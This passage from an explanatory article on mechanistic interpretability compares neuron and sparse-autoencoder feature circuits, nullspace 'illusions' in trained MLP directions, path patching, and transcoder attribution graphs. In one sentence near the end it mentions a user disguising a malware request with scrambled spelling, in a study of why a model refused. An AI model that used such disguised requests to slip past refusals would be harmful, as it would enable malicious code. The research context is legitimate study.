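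The two studies also ablate different components. The earlier one let a circuit include nodes from attention, MLPs and the residual stream, and set everything outside the circuit to its mean value. When Arora and colleagues tested a circuit of MLP neurons, they overwrote only the other MLP neurons, so attention could still carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb's position. The 200 neurons are therefore only the MLP part of the mechanism, and their count isn't directly comparable with the 100 nodes in Pythia-70M. The comparison with MLP features in Llama is fairer, because attention kept running there too.

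### What counts as one unit?

Each error term in a feature circuit counts as one node, although in Pythia-70M it is a vector of 512 numbers. If ten of the 100 nodes were error terms, they would contain 5,120 numbers, more than three times the number of neurons in the 1,500-neuron circuit. Marks and colleagues say that error nodes and neurons can't be fairly compared.

The completeness test is better evidence for features, since removing a few of them ended the behaviour even with every error term still in place. Ending it by removing neurons took hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma 2 2B. But these neurons were again output coordinates and similar units, so the test doesn't show how many hidden neurons would have to be removed.

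The Llama experiments also allowed error terms in the feature circuits. These should have helped the feature circuits, which makes it more impressive that the neuron circuits did about as well.

The count also depends on how a study treats token positions. In the circuit that Arora and colleagues found for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears at three positions, so it counts three times. A study that adds up a neuron's scores over all positions would count it once. Both rules are reasonable, but totals counted under different rules aren't comparable. Counting by position makes more sense for agreement templates, where the subject is always in the same place, than for ordinary text.

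Dictionary size is harder to adjust for. A larger dictionary contains more candidate directions, so one of them is more likely to suit the task.

One possible correction is to count the bits needed to name the units, where picking one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits. The Pythia dictionaries have 64 features per coordinate, so naming a feature takes 6 bits more than naming a coordinate. One token position has about 10,000 coordinates, so naming a coordinate takes about 13 bits and naming a feature about 19. Naming 100 features therefore takes about 1,900 bits, compared with about 19,500 for 1,500 coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP dictionaries contain 1,048,576 features in total and the model has 458,752 hidden neurons, so the difference is only about 1 bit per unit. The correction changes neither result much, but it omits the information needed to specify the learned directions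 themselves, which aren't part of the model.

Dictionary width seems to have had little influence on circuit size in these experiments. For Gemma 2 2B, Arora and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer, and the wider SAEs gave circuits of similar size. Feature splitting apparently didn't make those circuits larger on subject-verb agreement, though in principle it could have.

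### Do the same units recur across prompts?

A small circuit is less useful if its units change with every prompt, or if the same units appear for every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for both problems in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models of at most 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of science exam questions.

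For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the units with a version of IG and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit contains the units that made the cut on at least half of its prompts. They then measured two properties:

- Consistency is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy when they removed a task's own circuit, minus the average drop on that task when they removed the other tasks' circuits.

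Circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers had a median consistency of 88.6%, but their specificity gap averaged only 0.7 percentage points. Removing another task's circuit did about as much damage to a task as removing its own, because the circuits contained mostly the same MLP layers. Neuron circuits had a median consistency of 3.9%, but their specificity gap averaged 29.4 points.

For Gemma 2 2B, they also tested SAE features. The table shows averages over the six tasks, with the specificity gap as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

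| Unit | Consistency | Specificity gap | Average size of a task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 91% to 100% (range) | −0.2% | about 23 |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

Features were slightly more consistent than neurons, mostly because of addition, where features scored 41% and neurons 4%. On the other five tasks, features averaged about 13% and neurons about 10%. Li and Subramani conclude that feature circuits behave much like neuron circuits but need only a tenth as many units.

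The tenfold difference may come from how the circuits were chosen. Each prompt's neuron circuit contained 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000. Its feature circuit contained 10% of only the features that differed between the clean and corrupted prompts, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The selection method therefore made the feature circuit 8 to 22 times smaller, whatever the model was doing. The comparison is still informative, because removing 226 features did about as much damage as removing 2,242 neurons. But removing a smaller set of well-chosen neurons might have done the same damage, so a better test would be to find the smallest sufficient set of neurons and the smallest sufficient set of features.

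The SAEs also decomposed the residual stream, so removing one of their features can delete information from attention, MLPs and the token embeddings together, while removing a neuron deletes only that neuron's contribution. The SAEs left 6% to 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and the experiment kept that error fixed.

Low consistency doesn't contradict the 200-neuron result either. If the same 200 neurons produced the whole effect on every prompt, and the other 23,800 in each prompt's circuit were noise, the consistency score would be under 1% even though the mechanism never changed. The agreement circuits came from averages over 300 pairs and worked on new pairs, so at least some neurons must matter consistently on that task.

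We would learn little about how the model does IOI from counting the features shared across prompts. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

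The circuit also depends on the ranking method. RelP and the version of IG produced neuron circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.16, where overlap is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 200 neurons each would then share about 55. If both circuits passed a faithfulness test, we would know that each was sufficient, but not which neurons the model normally relies on.

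### Can people interpret the neurons?

A larger circuit could be more useful than a smaller one if its units were easier to understand. Marks and colleagues report ratings that favour SAE features, but these don't settle the question because the neurons they tested were again neurons in the broad sense. They also tried to find the gender-related neurons in their biography classifier by hand, but gave up because essentially none of the neurons in its circuit were interpretable. Hidden neurons might have been easier to interpret.

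Arora and colleagues studied this question on a task that other researchers had already analyzed with cross-layer transcoders. These are sparse substitutes for MLPs, and their features can write to several later layers. In the task, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require it to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

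They traced each answer from the sum of the model's five highest logits and kept neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum, excluding 12 neurons that were active on every dataset. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. They read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, picked out the 23 whose descriptions were meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match those from the transcoder study.

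They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

This is good evidence that some hidden neurons have understandable roles in multi-step recall. It is weaker evidence that people can understand the whole circuit. The 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257, and the researchers chose them for their descriptions. They tested whether scaling the groups changes the answer, but not whether the 23 neurons are enough to produce it. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

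The automatic descriptions can also be misleading. Using 10,000 addition problems, the researchers found a neuron for each last digit of the answer. For each neuron, a random sum ending in its digit had at least a 90% chance of getting a higher attribution score than a random sum ending in another digit. The description of the neuron for sums ending in 7 instead mentions years in texts about US presidents. Without labelled problems, a researcher reading the descriptions would probably have missed this neuron's role in addition.

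### Missing comparisons

None of these three studies ranked the hidden neurons of Pythia-70M with RelP, so we can't tell how much of the original gap was specific to that model. Pythia has plain MLPs, whereas Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 have gated ones. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model hold more features while keeping its neurons sparse. If so, a neuron circuit in Pythia-70M could still be larger than a feature circuit, even if it were built from hidden neurons ranked with RelP.

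They also compared hidden neurons with SAEs trained on the MLP's output, not on the hidden vector. That comparison changes both the place in the MLP and the set of directions. Comparing the neurons with an SAE trained on the hidden vector would directly test whether learned directions give smaller circuits than single neurons in the same place.

The transcoder studies leave a similar gap. According to Arora and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) selected the neurons for its baseline by how active they were, rather than by the gradient-based tracing it used for transcoder features. An active neuron may have little effect on the answer, so this baseline probably understates how well a circuit of neurons can perform.

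The evidence that hidden neurons match SAE features in faithfulness and completeness comes only from subject-verb agreement. That task depends on a single grammatical property that is very common in ordinary text, so a model could plausibly devote neurons to it. Facts about thousands of individual people are a harder case. Nanda and colleagues couldn't trace the lookup of athletes' sports to particular neurons, so features might have a larger advantage there. The state-capital questions involve factual recall, but Arora and colleagues didn't build feature circuits for them.

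## Can a direction inside an MLP seem important when the layer is not?

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without reference to any task, but a researcher can also train a direction for one task, adjusting it until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this training can succeed even in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task.

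### A direction in layer 8 of GPT-2 small

On IOI, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The signal depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read it and attend to the other name. MLP 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found that it mattered little.

Makelov and colleagues patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Mary and John went to the store" and "John and Mary went to the store", both followed by "John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary" for both, but the position signal differs, so copying that signal from one to the other should push the model towards "John".

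They trained a direction in MLP 8's space of 3,072 neurons using distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent on the patched model's output. They then tested it on new names, objects and sentence templates. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

| What the patch replaces at the last token | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
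|---|---|---|
| All neurons of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A 100% drop in the model's preference for the right answer would make the two names equally likely. Patching all of MLP 8 slightly strengthened that preference, but patching one direction inside the layer removed almost half of the preference.

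### How the patch creates an effect

Let W_out be the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output directions w_i. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the layer's output by

Δm = (d·(a′ − a)) W_out d

W_out maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it sends at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space to zero. These dimensions form its nullspace, and changing the neurons along them has no effect on the output. Now split d into n + r, where n lies in the nullspace and r is perpendicular to it. Because W_out n = 0,

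Δm = (n·(a′ − a) + r·(a′ − a)) W_out r

The bracket determines how far the output moves, and W_out r determines the direction. The nullspace part n affects only the distance. If the two prompts differ along n but not along r, the patch turns a difference that normally doesn't affect the layer's output into a movement along W_out r. Makelov and colleagues call n causally disconnected and r dormant.

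Consider a hidden space with two coordinates, p and q. The output doesn't depend on p, and the score is 3 + 2q. The activation is (2, 0) on the prompt being patched and (−2, 0) on the other prompt, so only p differs.

| Patch | Activation afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 3 |
| p alone | (−2, 0) | 3 |
| q alone | (2, 0) | 3 |
| Both coordinates (the whole layer) | (−2, 0) | 3 |
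| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −2) | −1 |

The two activations have components of √2 and −√2 along (1, 1)/√2. The patch therefore adds (−2, −2), which is −2√2 times that direction. This moves q to −2, although q is 0 on both prompts.

Patching along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, 2) and a score of 7. The two diagonal patches have effects of −4 and +4. Patching both directions together is the same as patching the whole layer, and has an effect of 0. So we could also describe this layer as containing two directions whose effects cancel, much like two neurons with opposite effects.

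If the prompts don't differ along the dormant direction, the effect is largest when n and r have equal lengths. In the trained direction, their lengths were about 0.65 and 0.75.

### Removing the part that can't affect the output

To detect the problem, Makelov and colleagues removed n and patched along r alone. This reduced the drop in logit difference from 46.7% to 13.5%. Patching along n alone necessarily had no effect.

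Once r is rescaled to length 1, this patch still moves the output along W_out r, but the distance now depends only on how the layer's outputs differ between the two prompts. The check therefore tests whether that difference is large enough to explain the original effect.

Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later layer, so the researchers instead removed the part of the trained direction that has no effect through the query matrices of three heads that read the position signal. This only reduced the drop from 140.7% to 127.5%. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names. DAS can therefore find a direction that the model seems to use.

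The most convincing evidence came from an MLP with random weights. Makelov and colleagues left MLP 8 in place, fed the same input to a random MLP with outputs of similar size, and trained a direction in the random MLP's neurons. They then patched this direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to MLP 8's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction did. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction isn't evidence that MLP 8 has learned anything about them.

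Using more dimensions didn't solve the problem. A trained 100-dimensional subspace of MLP 8 lowered the logit difference by 62%, but Makelov and colleagues report that it also relied on the nullspace.

### Why these directions may be common

Suppose that one component writes a feature to the residual stream along a direction v, and a component several layers later reads it. Makelov and colleagues argue that any MLP layer between them probably contains both of the ingredients needed:

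- W_out can usually produce any vector in the residual stream, so some combination of neurons would write along v. It is dormant if the layer doesn't normally write along v.
- The MLP also receives the feature as part of its input. Its first matrix and nonlinearity preserve enough information to recover the feature from the neurons, including from their component in the nullspace.

Neither ingredient requires the layer to be involved in the task. The researchers support each step with measurements of real models but demonstrated the full effect only on IOI and factual recall.

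The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), tested factual recall with 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. For each pair, the researchers trained a direction to replace one answer with the other, such as "Paris" with "Rome". Patching along these directions changed the answers, but patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. Removing the nullspace part of the directions eliminated their effect.

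This may also explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues prove that every patch along a hidden direction has the same effect on the layer's output at that token as some small ROME-style edit to W_out. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could also approximate ROME's edits by intervening on one hidden direction. When they removed the direction's nullspace part, the edits almost completely stopped working. A successful edit may therefore activate a dormant direction instead of changing a stored fact.

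### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They see no reason to expect natural activations to avoid the nullspace, so they argue that a good distributed representation will often lie partly inside it. In their view, these directions reflect the network's geometry, and the check can reject correct explanations.

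Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals x. The third neuron carries the signal, but when they remove the nullspace part of its direction, only 20% of the patch effect remains.

The 20% figure depends on leaving r at its shortened length. They say that rescaling r to length 1 would make the loss even larger, but under the patch formula rescaling removes the loss. With x = 1 and a replacement input of 5, the rescaled patch outputs 5, which is the full effect. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled check, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, more than the correct neuron. The check therefore fails to separate the two directions in this network, because the output is a single number and every direction that affects it has the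 same r apart from scale. GPT-2 small's MLP output has 768 coordinates, so this example is weak evidence of how well the check works there.

More seriously, the check can't distinguish a dormant direction from real cancellation. If the layer's output stays the same because two neurons cancel, both fail the check even though the model computes both contributions. Makelov and colleagues accept that MLP 8 could contain cancelling signals, but they consider this unlikely because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly, probably in many layers, and because random weights produce the same result.

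Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect. The patch flipped only about 4% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the percentage drop in logit difference can be misleading. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% although the answer doesn't change.

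That example starts from a near tie, but the average logit difference in this experiment was about 3.3, so a 46.7% drop is roughly 1.5 logits. Four heads write the position signal, so we shouldn't expect one component alone to flip many answers. Researchers who rank components by logit difference would probably notice an effect this large and include MLP 8 in the circuit.

Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to produce one known answer. This experiment shows how easily a search can overfit, but it is weak evidence about directions that work on new prompts. The IOI result doesn't have this problem.

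The two groups disagree less about MLP 8 than the exchange suggests. Wu and colleagues also conclude from their own DAS experiments that its activations contain hardly any information about name position. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

The patch effect is real, and it shows that later layers respond to a vector that MLP 8 could write. It doesn't show that MLP 8 normally writes that vector, or that the model uses this direction to represent name position. "Illusion" seems a fair description of those two claims. Calling them that assumes that MLP layers are meaningful units, since rotating the toy network's hidden coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the correct one. In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream.

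### Activations the model doesn't normally produce

The patched activation (0, −2) in the two-dimensional example lies outside the values the layer normally takes. Grant and colleagues measured this kind of shift in Llama-family models for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and patching with a version of DAS. They used earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. For all three methods, the distance between the altered and natural activations was greater than the baseline distance between natural samples.

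Grant and colleagues also show how such a shift can mislead, using an example with three ReLU neurons in which a positive total means class A. Each class has two natural inputs, and the patch adds the average difference between the classes to the class B inputs.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
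| Class B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the class to A, so the output alone would not distinguish them, but the first works only through neuron 3, which no natural input activates. In an extended version of this network, the same activation also changes the output to a third class in some contexts, so a patch that looks safe on the test prompts may behave differently on other prompts.

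As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty during DAS training. They average natural activations that already have the values the patch should produce, and penalise the patched activation for being far from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift without making the patches less accurate.

They also tested the penalty on an artificial task with ten classes. Training on the network's answers alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032, while training on a modified version of the penalty alone gave 0.007. Both reached at least 99.7% accuracy. Directions trained with the penalty also transferred better to a related task. They warn that smaller shifts don't guarantee that the patch avoids inactive pathways, and that they tested the modified penalty only in simple artificial settings.

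In the two-dimensional example, the penalty would favour patching p, which produces the natural activation (−2, 0), over patching the diagonal. Patching p has no effect on the score, so the search would correctly find no useful direction.

### Which units are most exposed

A direction in the hidden space is most likely to seem important when the layer is not if it was trained on the model's answers, because the search rewards any combination of n and r that changes the answer. Training on only a few prompts increases this risk. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because it carries everything that earlier layers pass on at that position.

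A direction calculated as the average difference between two groups of activations is less prone to this problem. When the difference is similar across prompts, patching along the direction nearly reproduces the whole-layer patch, so it can't have a large effect if patching the whole layer has none. As the ReLU example shows, patching along the direction can still create unnatural activations.

SAE features are in between because their training doesn't reward changing the answer, but choosing the few with the largest effects from many thousands is still a kind of search. Features trained on the hidden vector can also have components in the nullspace of W_out, unlike features trained on the MLP's output.

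Single neurons are the least exposed of these to this problem, because the architecture fixes them before anyone chooses a task and because patching a neuron changes its contribution to the output exactly as switching prompts does. When the prompt switches, however, other neurons may offset that change. Neurons still lie largely in the nullspace. In GPT-2 small, it contains at least 75% of a neuron direction's squared length on average.

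## What changes when the unit is a path through an MLP?

Patching a layer, neuron or feature changes what every later component receives from it, whereas path patching changes only what one chosen component receives. Wang and colleagues introduced the method for attention heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths from a model's input to its output.

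### One MLP, two routes to the output

Take a network with two MLP layers, A and B, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

h = x + A(x)

output = h + B(h)

Substituting the first line into the second and numbering each copy of x gives

output = x₀ + A(x₁) + B(x₂ + A(x₃))

Each copy of x starts one path. The path from x₀ skips both layers, the one from x₁ goes through A only, the one from x₂ goes through B only, and the one from x₃ goes through A and then B. Setting one copy to its value on another prompt patches only that path. Each added layer doubles the number of paths, so the 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small give 4,096 paths, even without counting paths through attention.

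In a full model, patching what A sends to B takes four steps:

1. Run the second prompt and save A's output, m_A′.
2. Run the first prompt and save the output of every block.
3. Recompute B with m_A′ in place of m_A, keeping the rest of B's input as it was on the first prompt.
4. Run the first prompt again with B's output set to this new value, and let the blocks after B recompute.

Step 3 holds the blocks between A and B at their original values, so it isolates the direct route. If those blocks recompute, the patch covers every route from A to B.

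As in the self-repair experiments, A's direct effect excludes the responses of later blocks, and its total effect includes them. In the two-layer network, if the score is a fixed direction u dotted with the output, then

direct effect = u·(m_A′ − m_A)

effect through B = u·(B(x + m_A′) − B(x + m_A))

and the total effect is the sum of the two. In a real model the sum is only approximate, because of the final normalisation and because blocks after B read from both A and B.

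Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Suppose A writes an amount a along one direction, where a is 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. This directly adds 2a to the score, but a neuron in B also reads a and subtracts 3a from it. The rest of the network contributes 3.

| What the patch replaces | a on the direct route | a as read by B | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
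| The direct route | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| The route through B | 1 | 0 | 5 | +3 |
| Both (an ordinary patch of A) | 0 | 0 | 3 | +1 |

A's direct effect supports the answer, but its total effect works against it. The direct effect describes what A writes, and the total effect describes how the model would behave without A's contribution. The erasing neurons found in self-repair studies usually cancel only part of what they respond to, so the total effect is smaller than the direct effect but has the same sign. Separating the two effects is also useful when their signs agree, as in the greater-than study, where it showed that MLP 8 works mostly through later MLPs.

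Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mainly use path patching to test whole explanations. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, feeds the other prompt into all the remaining paths, and measures how much the output changes on average. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the average change when every path gets the other prompt. They tried this on attention heads that continue repeated phrases, in a two-layer model with no MLPs. The simplest explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the heads' effect, and adding more paths raised this to 73.5%.

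This test has limitations that matter for MLPs. If the neuron in B subtracted 2a instead of 3a, the two routes would cancel, and an explanation that left out both would pass. The test also measures only whether the listed paths are sufficient, so if a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, any majority of them counts as a full explanation.

### Why a path through an MLP has no fixed weight

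In the expanded formula, x₀ and A(x₁) add directly to the output, but B applies its nonlinearity to x₂ and A(x₃) together, so the effect of each depends on the other. For example, suppose the path from A contributes +1 to the pre-activation of a ReLU neuron in B on three different prompts.

| Contribution of everything else | Activation with the path | Activation without it | Effect of removing the path |
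|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The path supplies the same amount each time, yet its effect ranges from the full amount to nothing.

A whole layer combines thousands of these responses. Let v_i be row i of W_in, which is the direction that neuron i reads. If a small change of size t along a direction d enters a plain MLP, and a later component reads the MLP's output along a direction e, that component's reading changes by approximately

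t · Σ (e·w_i) φ′(z_i) (v_i·d), summed over all neurons i

The dot products depend only on the weights, but the slope φ′(z_i) depends on the neuron's entire input, so we have to recompute the sum for every prompt. In a gated MLP, the second factor u_i also varies.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why this is a problem for circuits of SAE features. Suppose patching on one prompt shows that a pre-MLP feature for Polish surnames activates a post-MLP feature. We still don't know whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether the Polish feature is active on some prompts where the later one isn't. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer, but it no longer describes the connection on any particular prompt.

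### Feature-to-feature weights

A transcoder is a substitute for the MLP layer. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts the layer's output from the layer's input x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

m ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_K d_K + b_dec

It has the same form as a plain MLP but many more hidden units, and training penalises the sum of the f_i so that few are active at once. Each feature has an input direction e_i (row i of W_enc) and an output direction d_i.

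Now take feature i in an earlier layer and feature j in a later one, at the same token position. The weight between them follows from the additive residual stream:

1. Feature j's activation is ReLU(e_j·x + b_j), where x is the input to the later layer.
2. Up to normalisation, x is a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks, so e_j·x is a sum with one term for each of them.
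3. The earlier MLP's term is e_j·m. Replacing m with the transcoder's output splits this into one term per feature, plus a constant.
4. The term for feature i is

contribution of i to j = f_i (d_i·e_j)

The dot product d_i·e_j depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. The activation f_i varies with the prompt. The normalisation before the later layer also varies, but it scales all the contributions to feature j equally.

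A feature's contribution can differ from the effect of patching it. If f_i is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, feature i contributes 2 to feature j. If everything else adds up to −0.8, feature j has an activation of 1.2. Removing feature i lowers this to 0, a change of −1.2 rather than −2, because the ReLU stops it from going below zero. The formula covers only the direct route. Routes through MLPs in between consist of several such steps, each with its own ReLU. For a route through an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed and multiply by the head's attention to the earlier token, which depends on the prompt.

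The weight between two neurons is also the same for every prompt. If neuron i writes along w_i and neuron k in a later layer reads along v_k, that weight is w_i·v_k. The problem described above arises when a path runs from one SAE feature to another through a layer of neurons. Transcoders avoid it by making the hidden units themselves the features. Their advantage over neurons has to come from having fewer active units, or ones that are easier to interpret.

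There is some evidence that the fixed weights can help show what a feature responds to. The dot product between a feature's input direction and each token's embedding shows which tokens activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of Eastern European surnames. In blind tests, the researchers tried to work out what a feature responds to without seeing any text that activates it. For one feature in layer 8, they traced contributions from a semicolon feature at the current token and from features for an opening bracket, a surname and a year at earlier tokens. They correctly guessed that the layer 8 feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

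The drawback is that a transcoder only approximates the layer. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder raised the prediction loss no more than using an SAE reconstruction of similar sparsity. However, the learning rate had been tuned for transcoders, so the SAEs may have been at a disadvantage. In a blind rating of 50 features of each kind, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features were judged interpretable, which is too small a difference to favour either.

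### Greater-than with transcoder features

Dunefsky and colleagues studied MLP 10 of GPT-2 small, which Hanna and colleagues had already studied neuron by neuron. They ranked its neurons and transcoder features by how much their activations varied across all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". They then kept either the top k neurons or the top k features, set the rest to zero, and measured the greater-than score.

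With fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature made the score drop sharply. Without that feature, a handful of features recovered most of the original model's score, while it took many more neurons to reach the same level. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original model.

The 24th feature raises the logits of all years about equally, and the researchers suggest that this is why it does harm. But an equal boost leaves the odds between any two years unchanged, so the feature's direct effect can't fully explain the drop. Some of the damage may come through MLP 11, which takes MLP 10's output as input and can change its own output in response.

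Each of the top features responds to start years within some range and raises the logits of the years that follow, which suggests a simple mechanism. The fixed weights are consistent with this. The first-layer features most strongly connected to the top features through an attention head in layer 9 had two-digit numbers among their top tokens, although only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

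The experiment probably makes neuron circuits look larger than they need to be. Variance measures how much a unit changes, not how much it affects the answer, and the agreement experiments showed that a better ranking can shrink a neuron circuit considerably. A fairer test would rank both kinds of unit by effect and replace units outside the circuit with their means instead of zeros.

### Cross-layer transcoders

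With one transcoder per layer, a graph of connections can contain long, repetitive chains in which similar features in successive layers activate each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used cross-layer transcoders to shorten these chains. A cross-layer feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate output direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. The reconstruction of one layer's MLP output is therefore a sum over features from that layer and all earlier ones.

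The cross-layer transcoders were trained on an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoders collapsed into features in layer 1. For one prompt of this kind, the average path from the input tokens to the output was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

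Some of the collapsed steps may be real, though. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the original model computes one thing in layer 3 and uses it to compute another in layer 10, a cross-layer feature in layer 3 can write layer 10's output directly. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, because one active feature may be penalised less than two. The substitute would then match the original model's outputs on the training data while skipping a step. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that cross-layer transcoders can be unfaithful in this way.

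The simplest check is to run the model with every MLP output replaced by its reconstruction. With the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model, the top next-token prediction matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so 50% isn't an average over ordinary text. Small reconstruction errors also compound from layer to layer.

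### A linear model for one prompt

Since the full substitute often disagrees with the original, Ameisen and colleagues built a more accurate version for each prompt they studied. They first ran the original model on the prompt and recorded three things, which they then held fixed:

- the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each token
- the factors by which the normalisation steps divide the residual stream
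- the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction, at every layer and position

The third item is the transcoder's error term. Adding it back makes every activation and logit match the original model exactly, so agreement on that prompt is guaranteed and isn't evidence that the mechanism is right.

With these parts frozen, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold that decides whether each feature is active. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

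edge(s → t) = f_s × w(s → t)

where w(s → t) adds up all the linear routes from s's output directions to t's input direction, either straight along the residual stream or through frozen attention. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation. The weight w is no longer fixed across prompts, because the attention patterns and normalisation factors come from one run. Each route still has a part that depends on the trained weights alone, but on routes through attention heads, the attention patterns scale that part differently on each prompt.

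Even on the straight route, the fixed weight between two features can mislead. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even though no ordinary text activates both. Many of the strongest weights into a feature for naming a game came from apparently unrelated features. Weighting the connections by how often features are active together gave more sensible results, but made the numbers depend on a dataset again. This correction also misses cases where one feature prevents another from activating, since such a pair is rarely active together.

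Error terms carry whatever the features fail to capture. They appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so their influence can't be traced back any further. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the input tokens, compared with 37% for per-layer transcoders. The rest came from error terms. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

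Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't explain why the model attends where it does. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word.

### Testing the graph on the original model

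Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on that model. They picked a group of features and changed their activations, often to the negative of the original value. They added the resulting change to the original model's MLP outputs over a range of layers, then recomputed the later layers with attention patterns still frozen. If the graph is right, the features it places downstream should change and the others should not.

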